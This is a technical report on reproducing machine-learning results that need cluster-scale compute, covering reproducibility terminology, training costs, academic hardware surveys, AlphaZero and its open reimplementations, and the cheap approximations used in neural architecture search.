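# Reproducing machine-learning results that need a computing cluster, and handling their reported figures as baselines

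## What reproducing a result means and what it costs

A machine-learning researcher who proposes a new method trains a model with it, measures the model on a standard test and publishes the score, which the next researcher tries to beat. This works only if other people can check the score. Very few people can check some of the best-known results, because producing them took hundreds or thousands of processors working together. Anyone who wants to compare a new method with such a result can either copy the published score, which comes from conditions they cannot match, or rerun the old method on less hardware and risk testing a weaker version of it.

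### The terms

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets their values. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error (the gradient), and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The researchers then save the parameters in a file called a checkpoint and score the model with an evaluation harness, which is software that gives the model test questions and marks its answers. Anyone with the checkpoint can repeat the scoring with little computing, but this checks only the score, not the training method.

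Hyperparameters are settings that researchers must choose before training starts, such as the batch size or the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Theory gives limited help in choosing good values, so researchers try several and keep the best. The tuning budget is the number of values they try, or the compute they use to try them.

Training also uses random numbers to set the starting parameters and shuffle the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random numbers, and a different seed gives a different score. The effect can be large in neural networks. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) describes cases where reruns with identical code, data and hyperparameters differed significantly in performance, and identifies reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as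 especially prone to this. Even with a fixed seed, a different graphics processor, compiler setting or software framework can also change the outcome. A published score is therefore one of a range of possible scores, and the paper may not report that range.

A baseline is the existing method that a researcher compares a new one against. It is a quoted baseline if the researcher copies its figure from an earlier paper, and a rerun baseline if the researcher runs the method again to get a new figure.

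The field has no settled vocabulary for checking results. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society for computing, gives badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original author's artifacts, meaning code and data, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with artifacts it developed independently. "Repeatability" means that the original team can obtain its own result again with its own code and data. Before 2020, ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. It swapped them after discussions with a standards body, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means what a "reproduced" badge means now.

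Machine-learning authors do not keep to either version. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that described their subject as repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. It found that the papers used these words interchangeably for eight different subjects. The most common subject, at 19.8% of the papers, was how to choose the best of several competing models, which is not about repeating anyone's experiment.

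Here, reproduction means other people obtaining a published result by any means. A rerun means running a method again, with the authors' code or an equivalent, to get a new figure. A reimplementation means writing new code for the method from the paper's description, without the authors' code.

The same result can also be defined more or less strictly. Semmelrock and colleagues adopt a scheme in which the strictest standard requires the same or a sufficiently similar output, a looser one requires only that the same analysis lead to the same interpretation, and the loosest requires only the same interpretation. The looser standards are enough for a reader who wants to know whether method A beats method B, but a reader who wants to put A's score in a table next to a new method needs the strictest one, because that comparison uses the number itself.

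### Where ordinary hardware falls short

Training compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) working for one hour. The measure is rough because GPUs differ in speed. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed short stretches of training and extrapolated to whole runs. They estimated that training Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, would take 370 days on one RTX 3090, a desktop card, and 34 days on one H100, a data-centre card.

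The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. Training RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with 350 million parameters, originally took about 1,000 GPUs for a day. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that the same training would take 50 days on eight A100s, the H100's predecessor, and nearly three years on a single RTX 3090. Accepting a longer run and using optimised software both help. Their version of Pythia-1B took 18 days on four A100s, or 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 GPU-days for the original run. Without the optimisations, it would have taken 41 days on the same four cards. Estimates based on the manufacturers' speed ratings were too optimistic by a factor of six, so a rerun budgeted from such calculations alone may take much longer than planned.

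Allowing more time for a run does not help if the model doesn't fit in memory. *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) itemises what standard reinforcement learning holds in memory for a model of seven billion parameters: two 16-bit copies of the weights at about 14 GiB each (one for generating answers, one for training), a 32-bit master copy at 28 GiB, and 57 GiB of running averages that the optimiser keeps for every parameter. The total is 113 GiB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. Khandelwal and colleagues could not train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on one card of any type they tried, even with a batch of a single example. Larger models can exceed the memory of larger machines too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model of the same name, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1,340 GB, while eight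 80 GB cards hold 640 GB.

Some ways of getting round the memory limit slow training but leave its mathematics unchanged, so the run is still the same experiment. The program can discard intermediate values and recompute them when needed, divide the model's data among several cards, or keep part of it in the computer's main memory. Other ways change the algorithm. Chung and Du cut the 113 GiB to 18 GiB by changing how weights and gradients are stored. They drop the 32-bit master copy and use a single 16-bit copy of the weights for both generating and training, with a small record of the rounding error. They also compress each gradient onto a small set of directions, which shrinks the optimiser's running averages from 57 GiB to less than one. In their measurements on a smaller model, the compression kept about 45% of the gradient's squared length. Their compressed runs averaged 43.0% on six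 mathematics tests, against 40.1% for ordinary uncompressed training. This helps anyone who wants to train a model with less memory, but a compressed run used as a baseline would overstate what the standard method achieves.

The remaining obstacle is the need to run many processors at once, which is easy to overstate because a large batch does not in itself require many GPUs. The program can process the batch in pieces, add up the gradients and update the parameters only at the end. Khandelwal and colleagues used this technique, gradient accumulation, to keep the original batch sizes throughout, though it fails for models with layers that compute statistics across the whole batch. Problems arise when the researcher shrinks the batch to save time, or when the method depends on many workers acting at once. In some reinforcement-learning systems, hundreds of workers play games or attempt problems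 while a separate process updates the model from whatever they have produced so far. With a tenth of the workers, that process must either wait or learn from fewer and older attempts. If it does not wait, the slower run is a different experiment, and a low score from it is weak evidence about the original method.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning run on a model of 32 billion parameters. Each round generated 8,192 answers of up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) before any learning took place. A small machine with room for the model could in principle produce those answers a few at a time, but a researcher with a deadline will ask for fewer or shorter answers.

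Scaling an experiment down is also difficult because settings that suit one size of model may not suit another. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on the same 800,000 examples, and the starting learning rate it used fell from 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the one with 70 billion. The model family also matters, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got a lower rate than a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A researcher who used the largest model's rate on the smallest would be training at a fifth of the rate DeepSeek chose, and could easily blame the method for the slow learning that followed. The same mistake can happen in reverse when someone tunes a method on a small model to save compute, then uses those settings on a larger one.

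People who cannot afford the original experiment often use a proxy task, which is a smaller and cheaper task substituted for the one in the claim, or a compute-matched comparison, in which each method gets the same amount of computation. A compute-matched comparison is fair at the scale used, but the ranking may not hold at the original scale, and this matters in several of the later cases.

### One run, priced

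For example, DeepSeek reports that the final stage of training R1 used 512 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for roughly 80 hours. That is 512 × 80 = 40,960 GPU-hours, or about $82,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that *DeepSeek-R1* assumes. Assuming no change in efficiency, the same work takes much longer on fewer GPUs. The last column covers a modest study of fifty runs, with ten hyperparameter settings and five seeds for each.

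| Hardware | One run | Fifty runs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 GPUs | 80 hours | 167 days |
| 8 GPUs (one machine) | 213 days | 29 years |
| 1 GPU | 4.7 years | 234 years |

Fifty runs take about two million GPU-hours, or $4.1 million. The two lower rows are hypothetical calculations, since a model of this size does not fit on one such card or even eight. The result is cluster-scale because it needs many linked processors at once, more than the roughly eight GPUs in a single machine.

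The $82,000 covers only one stage. R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same project, took 101,000 GPU-hours, and preparing the training data took another 5,000. These bring DeepSeek's total to $294,000, excluding the pretraining of the base model. The rate of $2 per GPU-hour is also low by recent standards. The prices that Chung and Du give for jobs on eight H100s in November 2026 work out at about $3.30 per GPU-hour, which would put the single stage near $135,000. Most papers cost much less to reproduce than R1, and this report covers the 2026 estimates of the cost of rerunning conference papers in its discussion of that year's mass reproduction.

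Published papers often omit or understate the computing used to produce their results. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted at eight conferences and found that only about one in six gave the number of GPUs. They also surveyed first authors, and for 140 papers they could compare the author's answer with the published figure. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of these cases and fewer in 15%. Respondents explained that some experiments never reached the final version and that they had reported only one of several hardware set-ups. Someone who plans a reproduction from the published figure will probably allow for the last successful run but not for the search that led to it.

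### What academics have

The same survey, the most recent on researchers' hardware, drew on 229 first authors, most of them academics, who answered for 312 papers. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and those with one to four made up roughly half or more in every year. Among the accepted papers that Hao and colleagues collected, the median was four GPUs and the mean 46, so a few very large projects used far more than the rest. These figures cover only completed work and leave out projects that nobody started for lack of hardware.

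The better source on access is a small survey that Khandelwal and colleagues ran in April 2024, with 50 academics at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which rules out cluster-scale work even for researchers willing to wait. Four GPUs for a week is 672 GPU-hours, under 2% of the R1 stage priced above. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), a paper on access and funding, still relies on the 2024 survey for this point, so newer figures on access seem to be lacking.

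GPUs are very unevenly distributed among researchers, which averages don't show. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the language-processing researchers who answered had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen of 229 people had more than a hundred each, and together they had 86% of all the GPUs in the survey.

*Resource Democratization* presents a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about access to compute, with little difference between universities and companies. Compute can still hold researchers back, because people choose projects that fit the machines they have. Someone with four GPUs does not usually plan a study that needs 512, and so has little reason to report a shortage. But a person who sets out to reproduce a particular result can't choose the size of the experiment,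 because the original study has already fixed it.

### How often reproduction succeeds

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest attempt by one person to measure how often machine-learning papers can be reproduced. Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff tried to reimplement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. He excluded any paper whose code he had seen before succeeding, and any whose authors he knew well. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He required at least 90% agreement with published rankings of algorithms, but only the right order of magnitude for claims of speed-ups by orders of magnitude. By these standards, he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

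Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with success. Readability had the strongest association. He reproduced all 45 papers he rated "excellent" and 14 of the 75 he rated "low". But the rating counts how many times he had to read a paper before he had a working implementation, so it partly measures the difficulty it is supposed to predict. The result for hyperparameters is more useful to an author. He reproduced 138 of the 192 papers that specified them and 21 of the 55 that did not. For 50 papers, he wrote to the authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and one of the other 24. He was less likely to reproduce papers with more equations per page. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference, as one might expect, because Raff refused to look at it.

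Raff's success in reproducing papers varied with the computing power they required. He reproduced 24 of the 29 papers that needed a consumer GPU, 135 of the 213 that needed only a desktop computer, and none of the ten that needed a cluster. At his overall success rate, ten failures in a row would happen by chance about four times in 100,000. He had access to a cluster, so a lack of hardware alone does not explain the failures. He suggested that software for distributed computing was immature compared with the tools for single GPUs, or that papers leave out details of how a cluster connects its machines and schedules its jobs, but he could not tell which. Ten papers from 2017 or earlier, attempted by one person, are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that renting the hardware may not be enough to reproduce work that needs a cluster.

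Two years later, Raff (2021) returned to the same papers in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* to study how long reproduction takes. Survival analysis comes from medicine, where it models the time until a patient dies and can include patients who are still alive when the study ends. Here the event is a successful reproduction, and a failed attempt counts as one that has not succeeded yet. Raff could establish times for 90 of the 162 successes, measured from the date he started each paper to the date the code was finished. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, in calendar time rather than continuous work. In the simpler of his two statistical models, "excellent" papers were reproduced at 4.46 times the baseline rate and "low" ones at 0.27 times.

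The second study does not confirm the finding about clusters, since required compute had no effect in its model. But Raff had no times for the failures, so he assigned each one, including the ten cluster papers, the mean of 218.8 days. He also cautioned that the significance figures were not strictly accurate. The failure to reproduce any of the ten cluster papers remains the better evidence.

Raff's method could not measure how much released code helps people who are willing to use it. To study this, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues took 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), allowing at most 40 hours of work on each. They attempted to reproduce 22. Seven of these came with both code and data, and the team reproduced five fully and one in part. The other 15 came with data only, and the team reproduced one fully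 and four in part. Counting partial reproductions, the success rates were 86% and 33%, but the difference is uncertain with so few papers, and an exact test on the counts gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. "In part" is also a generous category, since one matching experiment among many is enough. The team finished every experiment in only three of the 22 papers.

Poorly documented or incomplete code did little harm as long as the authors had released something readable, but confusion about data did more harm. In five studies, the dataset the team found online differed from the one in the paper, and all five attempts failed. Gundersen and colleagues also think Raff's 63.5% is probably too high for the field as a whole, because he chose papers that suited his own software library and became practised at that kind of method.

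They found no sign that a description of the computing infrastructure matters for reproduction, but their sample could hardly have shown one. They had excluded eight of the original 30 papers before starting because the work would have required new data or special hardware, and they gave up on some others that needed more hardware than they had. The eight included the 2016 paper by David Silver and colleagues on AlphaGo, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends.

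## AlphaZero and its open copies

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's sister company, announced it in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that the program started from the rules alone and reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. DeepMind published the method, and a year later some pseudocode, but not the working code or the trained networks. Anyone who wanted to check the result had to write their own version of the program and find the hardware to train it.

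### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, plus a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game. Before choosing a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. Each step, called a simulation, follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability from the network, have led to good positions so far and have rarely been tried in the search. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates its averages for the moves that led there. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move, then picked a move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it.

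The search normally chooses better moves than the network does alone, so the network can learn from it. For each position in a finished game, the program has the network's move probabilities **p** and its estimate *v*, the search's visit proportions **π**, and the actual result *z* (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this quantity:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

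The first term shrinks as the estimate approaches the real result, and the second shrinks as the network's probabilities approach the search's choices. The third penalizes large parameters. The updated network then guides the search in the next games, which give better training examples. AlphaZero repeated this for 700,000 training steps.

Most of the computing goes into playing the games. For chess, 5,000 of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) chips played 44 million games in nine hours, while 64 newer TPUs trained the network. A single TPU would have needed about five years to play them. The games must also keep pace with the training, or the network trains on the same positions too often and overfits, memorising them instead of learning general patterns. Facebook's researchers, whose copy is described next, found that training suffered when they had well under ten new games per training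 step.

Papers report different amounts of compute for AlphaZero's Go run. The preprint gives 34 hours of training, while the final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), gives 13 days. Both report 5,000 TPUs playing the games, which works out to 19 TPU-years for the preprint and 178 for the final version. Later papers also use a figure of 41 TPU-years, which corresponds to about three days. An efficiency claim measured against "AlphaZero's compute" could therefore change ninefold depending on the source.

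Silver and colleagues also reported that separate training runs reached similar strength. This is evidence that DeepMind could repeat its own result, but it didn't help outsiders do so. The 2018 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* called the cost of replicating AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, "probably too formidable" for researchers with average resources.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook had the resources to reimplement AlphaZero. Its researchers began early in 2018 and released the code and a trained network that May. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reported 14 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The full paper, *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), gave the record as 20 to 0. The program ran on one GPU with 50 seconds per move, while the professionals had unlimited time. The program also beat Leela Zero, then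 the strongest open Go program, by 980 games to 18.

Facebook first announced the score in that last comparison as 200 to 0 against Leela Zero, but the set-up had given Leela Zero less time than intended. The Leela Zero team pointed this out, and the corrected match ended 198 to 2. The error made little difference here, but Facebook could find and fix it within a day because both programs were available to run.

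The network that beat the professionals was a prototype, and the team had changed its code during training, so Tian and colleagues described it as not reproducible. They then trained a new network from scratch with a documented procedure, using 2,000 GPUs to play games and eight to train. The run took 16 days and produced 20 million games. No professionals played the new network. The claim that it is superhuman is a reasonable inference from its results against the prototype, which it matched after about a million training steps and later overtook.

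ELF OpenGo follows AlphaZero's method closely but not exactly. The team had to guess several settings that DeepMind's papers omitted or left unclear. One of them, the constant that balances trying new moves against pursuing good ones, has a large effect on the search. They tried 0.5, 1.5 and 5.0 in shortened training runs, and 1.5 clearly worked best. They could not find the size of AlphaZero's store of recent games, so they used AlphaGo Zero's. They also ran 1,600 simulations per move, twice AlphaZero's number, and used half its batch size.

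Training was less steady than a published learning curve might suggest. The network's strength rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, and lowering the learning rate did not reduce the swings. Ratings based on games between successive checkpoints kept climbing even during a period when the network got weaker, because each version only had to beat the one before. The network also never fully mastered ladders, long forced sequences of captures that human beginners learn early. Someone who saw such swings while training a smaller copy could easily suspect a bug in their own code.

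ELF OpenGo confirmed that people outside DeepMind could reach superhuman Go through self-play, working from the published description. It also supported updating the network continuously, as AlphaZero does, instead of waiting for each new version to win a test match, as AlphaGo Zero did. When Tian and colleagues trained small networks both ways for 12 hours on the same hardware, AlphaZero's method won all 100 games. They had no copy of AlphaZero to play against, so they could not show that ELF OpenGo was as strong, and they did not attempt chess or shogi.

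Facebook gave later researchers much more to work with. Besides the code, its *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) announced the release of all 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks.

### Leela Zero

Leela Zero reached a similar level without a cluster, but it took years, compared with days for DeepMind. Gian-Carlo Pascutto released it in October 2017 as an open copy of AlphaGo Zero, and volunteers donated time on their own graphics cards. Self-play suits this arrangement because each computer can play a whole game by itself and needs only an occasional copy of the latest network.

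Leela Zero's last networks were much stronger than ELF OpenGo, though they were also twice as deep. The project is imperfect evidence about the original method, because bugs slowed learning during the first 10% to 15% of the run and the volunteers sometimes trained on games from ELF OpenGo's then stronger networks. Some of Leela Zero's later strength therefore came from Facebook's work. Even so, the project showed that many ordinary computers, given enough time, can replace thousands of linked processors.

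Volunteers also tested the chess claim, which Facebook had not tested. In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, adapted Leela Zero into Leela Chess Zero. It later played Stockfish on roughly equal terms in several championships. These results are the best outside evidence that AlphaZero's method works for chess.

### KataGo

The large fall in compute came from changing the method. Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes training KataGo, a Go program, for 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. Wu estimated that ELF OpenGo's training took 74 GPU-years, about 50 times as much.

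Several of KataGo's changes get more information out of each game. An AlphaZero game gives the network only one result to learn from, so the network needs many quick games to learn to judge positions, but slow, deep searches to learn to choose moves. KataGo searches deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and learns only from the deep searches. It also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, so after a loss it gets direct feedback about which area it misjudged. Another change lets the network combine information from the whole board, and another removes from the training data the moves that the search tried only for exploration.

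Wu measured each change by leaving it out of a two-day run and estimating how much longer training would take to reach the same strength. The factors ranged from 1.25 to 1.65 and multiply to about 9. The headline figure of 50 is more than five times that. Wu thought the short runs understated the gains and attributed some of the gap to differences in software and infrastructure, but he did not have the thousands of processors needed to check.

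David Wu, who developed KataGo, had ELF OpenGo's network and reran it as a baseline. KataGo played three 400-game matches against it on a single GPU, one with equal numbers of simulations and two with equal time. For the timed matches, Wu ran ELF OpenGo in its own software and processed positions in batches, which suited ELF OpenGo. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games in each match. The claim that KataGo is stronger than ELF OpenGo is well supported, and anyone with one GPU can check it.

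KataGo's success is still not a reproduction of AlphaZero. DeepMind's main claim was that one general algorithm, given only the rules, could master three different games. KataGo also learns without human games, but Wu designed parts of it for Go. Its input marks which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, so its results don't show whether AlphaZero's network would have learned ladders unaided. Removing the Go-specific inputs and two small shortcuts made training take about 1.55 times as long, so together they explain only a small part of the saving. Even without them, KataGo would use different training targets and a different network from AlphaZero. Because of these differences, nobody would have treated a failure by KataGo as evidence against AlphaZero, so its success can't count as confirmation.

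### The match against Stockfish

DeepMind also needed a baseline, and for chess it chose Stockfish, the open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). The preprint reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses for AlphaZero. Chess programmers objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" by themselves in a statement that Pineta reposted in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*.

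One complaint was that each program had exactly one minute per move. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported that most competitions instead give each player a total time for the game. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spend longer on critical moves, and a fixed minute made that work useless. Romstad also said that the version was a year old and that nobody had properly tested it with so many search threads.

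The other main complaint was about memory. Stockfish keeps a hash table of positions it has already analysed, so that it doesn't have to analyse them again. DeepMind gave this table 1 GB. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that, at 70 million positions per second and 10 bytes each, Stockfish would overwrite the table about once a second. He thought 32 or 64 GB would have been suitable.

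For the *Science* paper, DeepMind ran the match again with Stockfish set up as it had been for the 2016 TCEC final.

| | Preprint, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 CPU cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 CPU cores |
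| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score (a draw counts half) | 64% | 57% |

AlphaZero also won matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a variant with a strong opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. The 2019 blog post *AlphaZero Match Conditions* quotes DeepMind's Matthew Lai as saying that no book would have satisfied everyone, so the team picked one that Stockfish had generated.

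The critics were right that the first match was a poor measurement, but the handicap did not decide who won. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% in the first match to 57% in the second, which cut its lead from about 100 Elo rating points to about 50, a larger drop than chance would normally explain. The new settings are a likely cause, but DeepMind also lengthened the games and reported a new training run, so the two results do not show how much each change mattered. Outsiders could not test the changes separately, because only DeepMind could run AlphaZero.

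The rematch did not make the hardware equal, and equal hardware is hard to define for these two programs. As Silver and colleagues note, Stockfish cannot use a TPU or GPU, and AlphaZero's design suits those chips rather than CPUs. Running both on the same CPU would slow AlphaZero's network drastically. Allowing both the same number of positions would favor AlphaZero, which examined about 60,000 per second to Stockfish's 60 million and so would get a thousand times as long. They could be matched on price or electricity, but the result would depend on the year and the supplier. DeepMind likened one of its TPUs to a Titan V, a graphics card on general sale. The 5,000 TPUs used in training were not used in the match.

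Varying the thinking time was a better approach than looking for an exact equivalence between the two machines. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, so even a reader who believes its machine was five times as powerful as Stockfish's can conclude that AlphaZero was stronger. This holds only for the versions that played. Stockfish had already improved by the time the *Science* paper appeared, and Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, thought Stockfish's latest release would probably beat AlphaZero under TCEC conditions. Nobody outside DeepMind could test this without AlphaZero's network.

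### Cheap training and today's engines

KataGo first appeared in February 2019, 14 months after the AlphaZero preprint. The November 2020 version of Wu's paper describes the 19-day run. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, KataGo's run would cost about $25,000 and ELF OpenGo's about $1.3 million. KataGo's run used more than one machine, but eight of the same GPUs could complete it in about nine weeks. Wu also reports that several people had trained KataGo to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU.

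Training the strongest open networks once again takes a great deal of computing. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which trained programs to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, puts the training of the latest KataGo networks at the time at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as much as the original run. Volunteers now supply the computing, as they did for Leela Zero. The study was possible because KataGo's networks are public, and nobody outside DeepMind can run the same test on AlphaZero.

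In Go, KataGo is still in active development, with a release in August 2026, while Leela Zero's last release was in April 2019. In chess, Leela Chess Zero had a release in November 2025, but Stockfish is now stronger. A researcher who needs a strong baseline in either game can therefore download one and run it on ordinary hardware. Training a chess program from scratch on a small budget is still a research problem. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) treats KataGo as the closest practical precedent, but cautions that the best way to divide computing between more games and deeper searches may differ between Go and chess.

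## Neural architecture search and its cheap approximations

A neural network's architecture specifies what each layer computes, how large it is and which other layers feed into it. People usually design architectures by hand. In neural architecture search, a program proposes designs, trains and scores each one, and uses the scores to choose what to propose next. Other researchers can check a winning design with fairly little compute, because they only have to train one network. Checking whether the search method explains the design's performance is much harder, because it means repeating the search, and the early searches took thousands of GPU-days. Researchers reduced the compute needed by estimating each design's score instead of measuring it fully, but the estimates often rank the designs in the wrong order.

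### The first searches

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small network called a controller to write each design as a list of choices, such as the height, width and number of filters in each layer. Their program then built the designed network and trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. The controller's reward was the cube of the trained network's accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training.

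After a batch of *m* designs, the program moved the controller's parameters θ in this direction:

(1/*m*) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(*a*ₜ | *a*ₜ₋₁, …, *a*₁; θ) (*R*ₖ − *b*)

Here *a*ₜ is the *t*-th choice in a design, P is the probability the controller assigned to that choice, *R*ₖ is the reward of the *k*-th design, and *b* is a running average of the rewards of earlier designs. The controller becomes more likely to repeat a design's choices if its reward is above *b*, and less likely if it is below.

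The method needs so much computation because the controller learns only from networks that the program has already trained. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. After they tuned its hyperparameters, the best design reached an error of 3.65%, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best comparable human-designed network.

Published accounts disagree about how long the search took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, gives two weeks. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days and is the better source, because both of the original paper's authors also worked on it. At 28 days, the search took 22,400 GPU-days, or about 538,000 GPU-hours. The final stage of DeepSeek-R1 took one-thirteenth as many GPU-hours, but on far faster GPUs.

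The 2017 paper introduced NASNet, a design from a search that used 500 newer GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. The earlier search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. A footnote in the paper mistakenly gives both totals in GPU-hours, so anyone who copied it would understate the compute used in each search by a factor of 24.

### Proxy tasks and shortened training

NASNet's search took less compute partly because it designed only a small building block, called a cell, and stacked copies of it to form the network. The same cell works with images of any size, so Zoph and colleagues could search on CIFAR-10 as a proxy task and then use the best cell on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their largest network classified 82.7% of ImageNet test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human-designed network.

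This shows that a search on a proxy task can find a good design, but not that it finds the best one for the real task. Of the three cells the paper reports, A, B and C, cell A was best on both datasets. Cell C had a lower error than B on CIFAR-10 (3.59% against 3.73%), but B was more accurate on ImageNet (72.8% against 72.5%). The gaps are small and the networks differed in size, so this is only a hint that the proxy can reverse a close ranking.

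Many later searches also use a smaller network during the search than in the final test. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 32 random designs at two different depths and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.54, so about 77% of pairs kept their order, and some designs moved by as many as 18 places. Chance alone could explain this reshuffling, because tau was only 0.48 when they trained 32 designs twice at the same depth with different seeds. Yang and colleagues nevertheless took the reshuffling as evidence that depth matters.

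Another way to save compute is to stop training early and score the unfinished network. This favours designs that learn quickly over designs that end up better. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) followed four designs from one search method and found that the design ranked first after 100 epochs was last after 600, while the one ranked third had moved up to first.

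Four designs are a very small sample, but a much larger dataset gives a similar result. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, trained about 423,000 designs for several lengths of time. Among the best tenth, the rank correlation between accuracy after 36 epochs and after 108 was only 0.365. Short training may still be enough to rule out poor designs, but it is a weak guide for choosing among the good ones, the choice that matters at the end of a search.

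### Weight sharing

Weight sharing saves the most computation. The program builds one large network containing every candidate operation. Each design is a path through this network and shares its parameters, so the program can score a design by switching on its path and testing it without further training. ENAS (Efficient Neural Architecture Search, 2018) combined this with a controller like Zoph and Le's. DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search, 2019) has no controller, and each connection in its large network instead computes a weighted mixture of all the candidate operations. Training adjusts the mixture weights, and the final design keeps the operations with the largest ones.

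Li and Talwalkar estimated that scoring one design on CIFAR-10 takes four GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and 0.8 minutes with weight sharing. ENAS reported a search that took half a GPU-day, compared with 2,000 GPU-days for NASNet.

The risk is that a design does well with its own parameters but badly with the shared ones, which are a compromise between many designs. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested this on sets of designs small enough that every design's true score could be known. For a set of 32 recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, they trained each design separately with ten seeds, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They then ranked the same designs with shared parameters. Over ten runs, the average tau between the two rankings was −0.004, so the shared-parameter ranking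 was no better than a random one.

For image networks, Yu and colleagues took the true scores from NAS-Bench-101. Tau fell steadily as the cells grew, from 0.441 for cells with three nodes to 0.195 for cells with seven. At 0.195, ranking with the shared parameters put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

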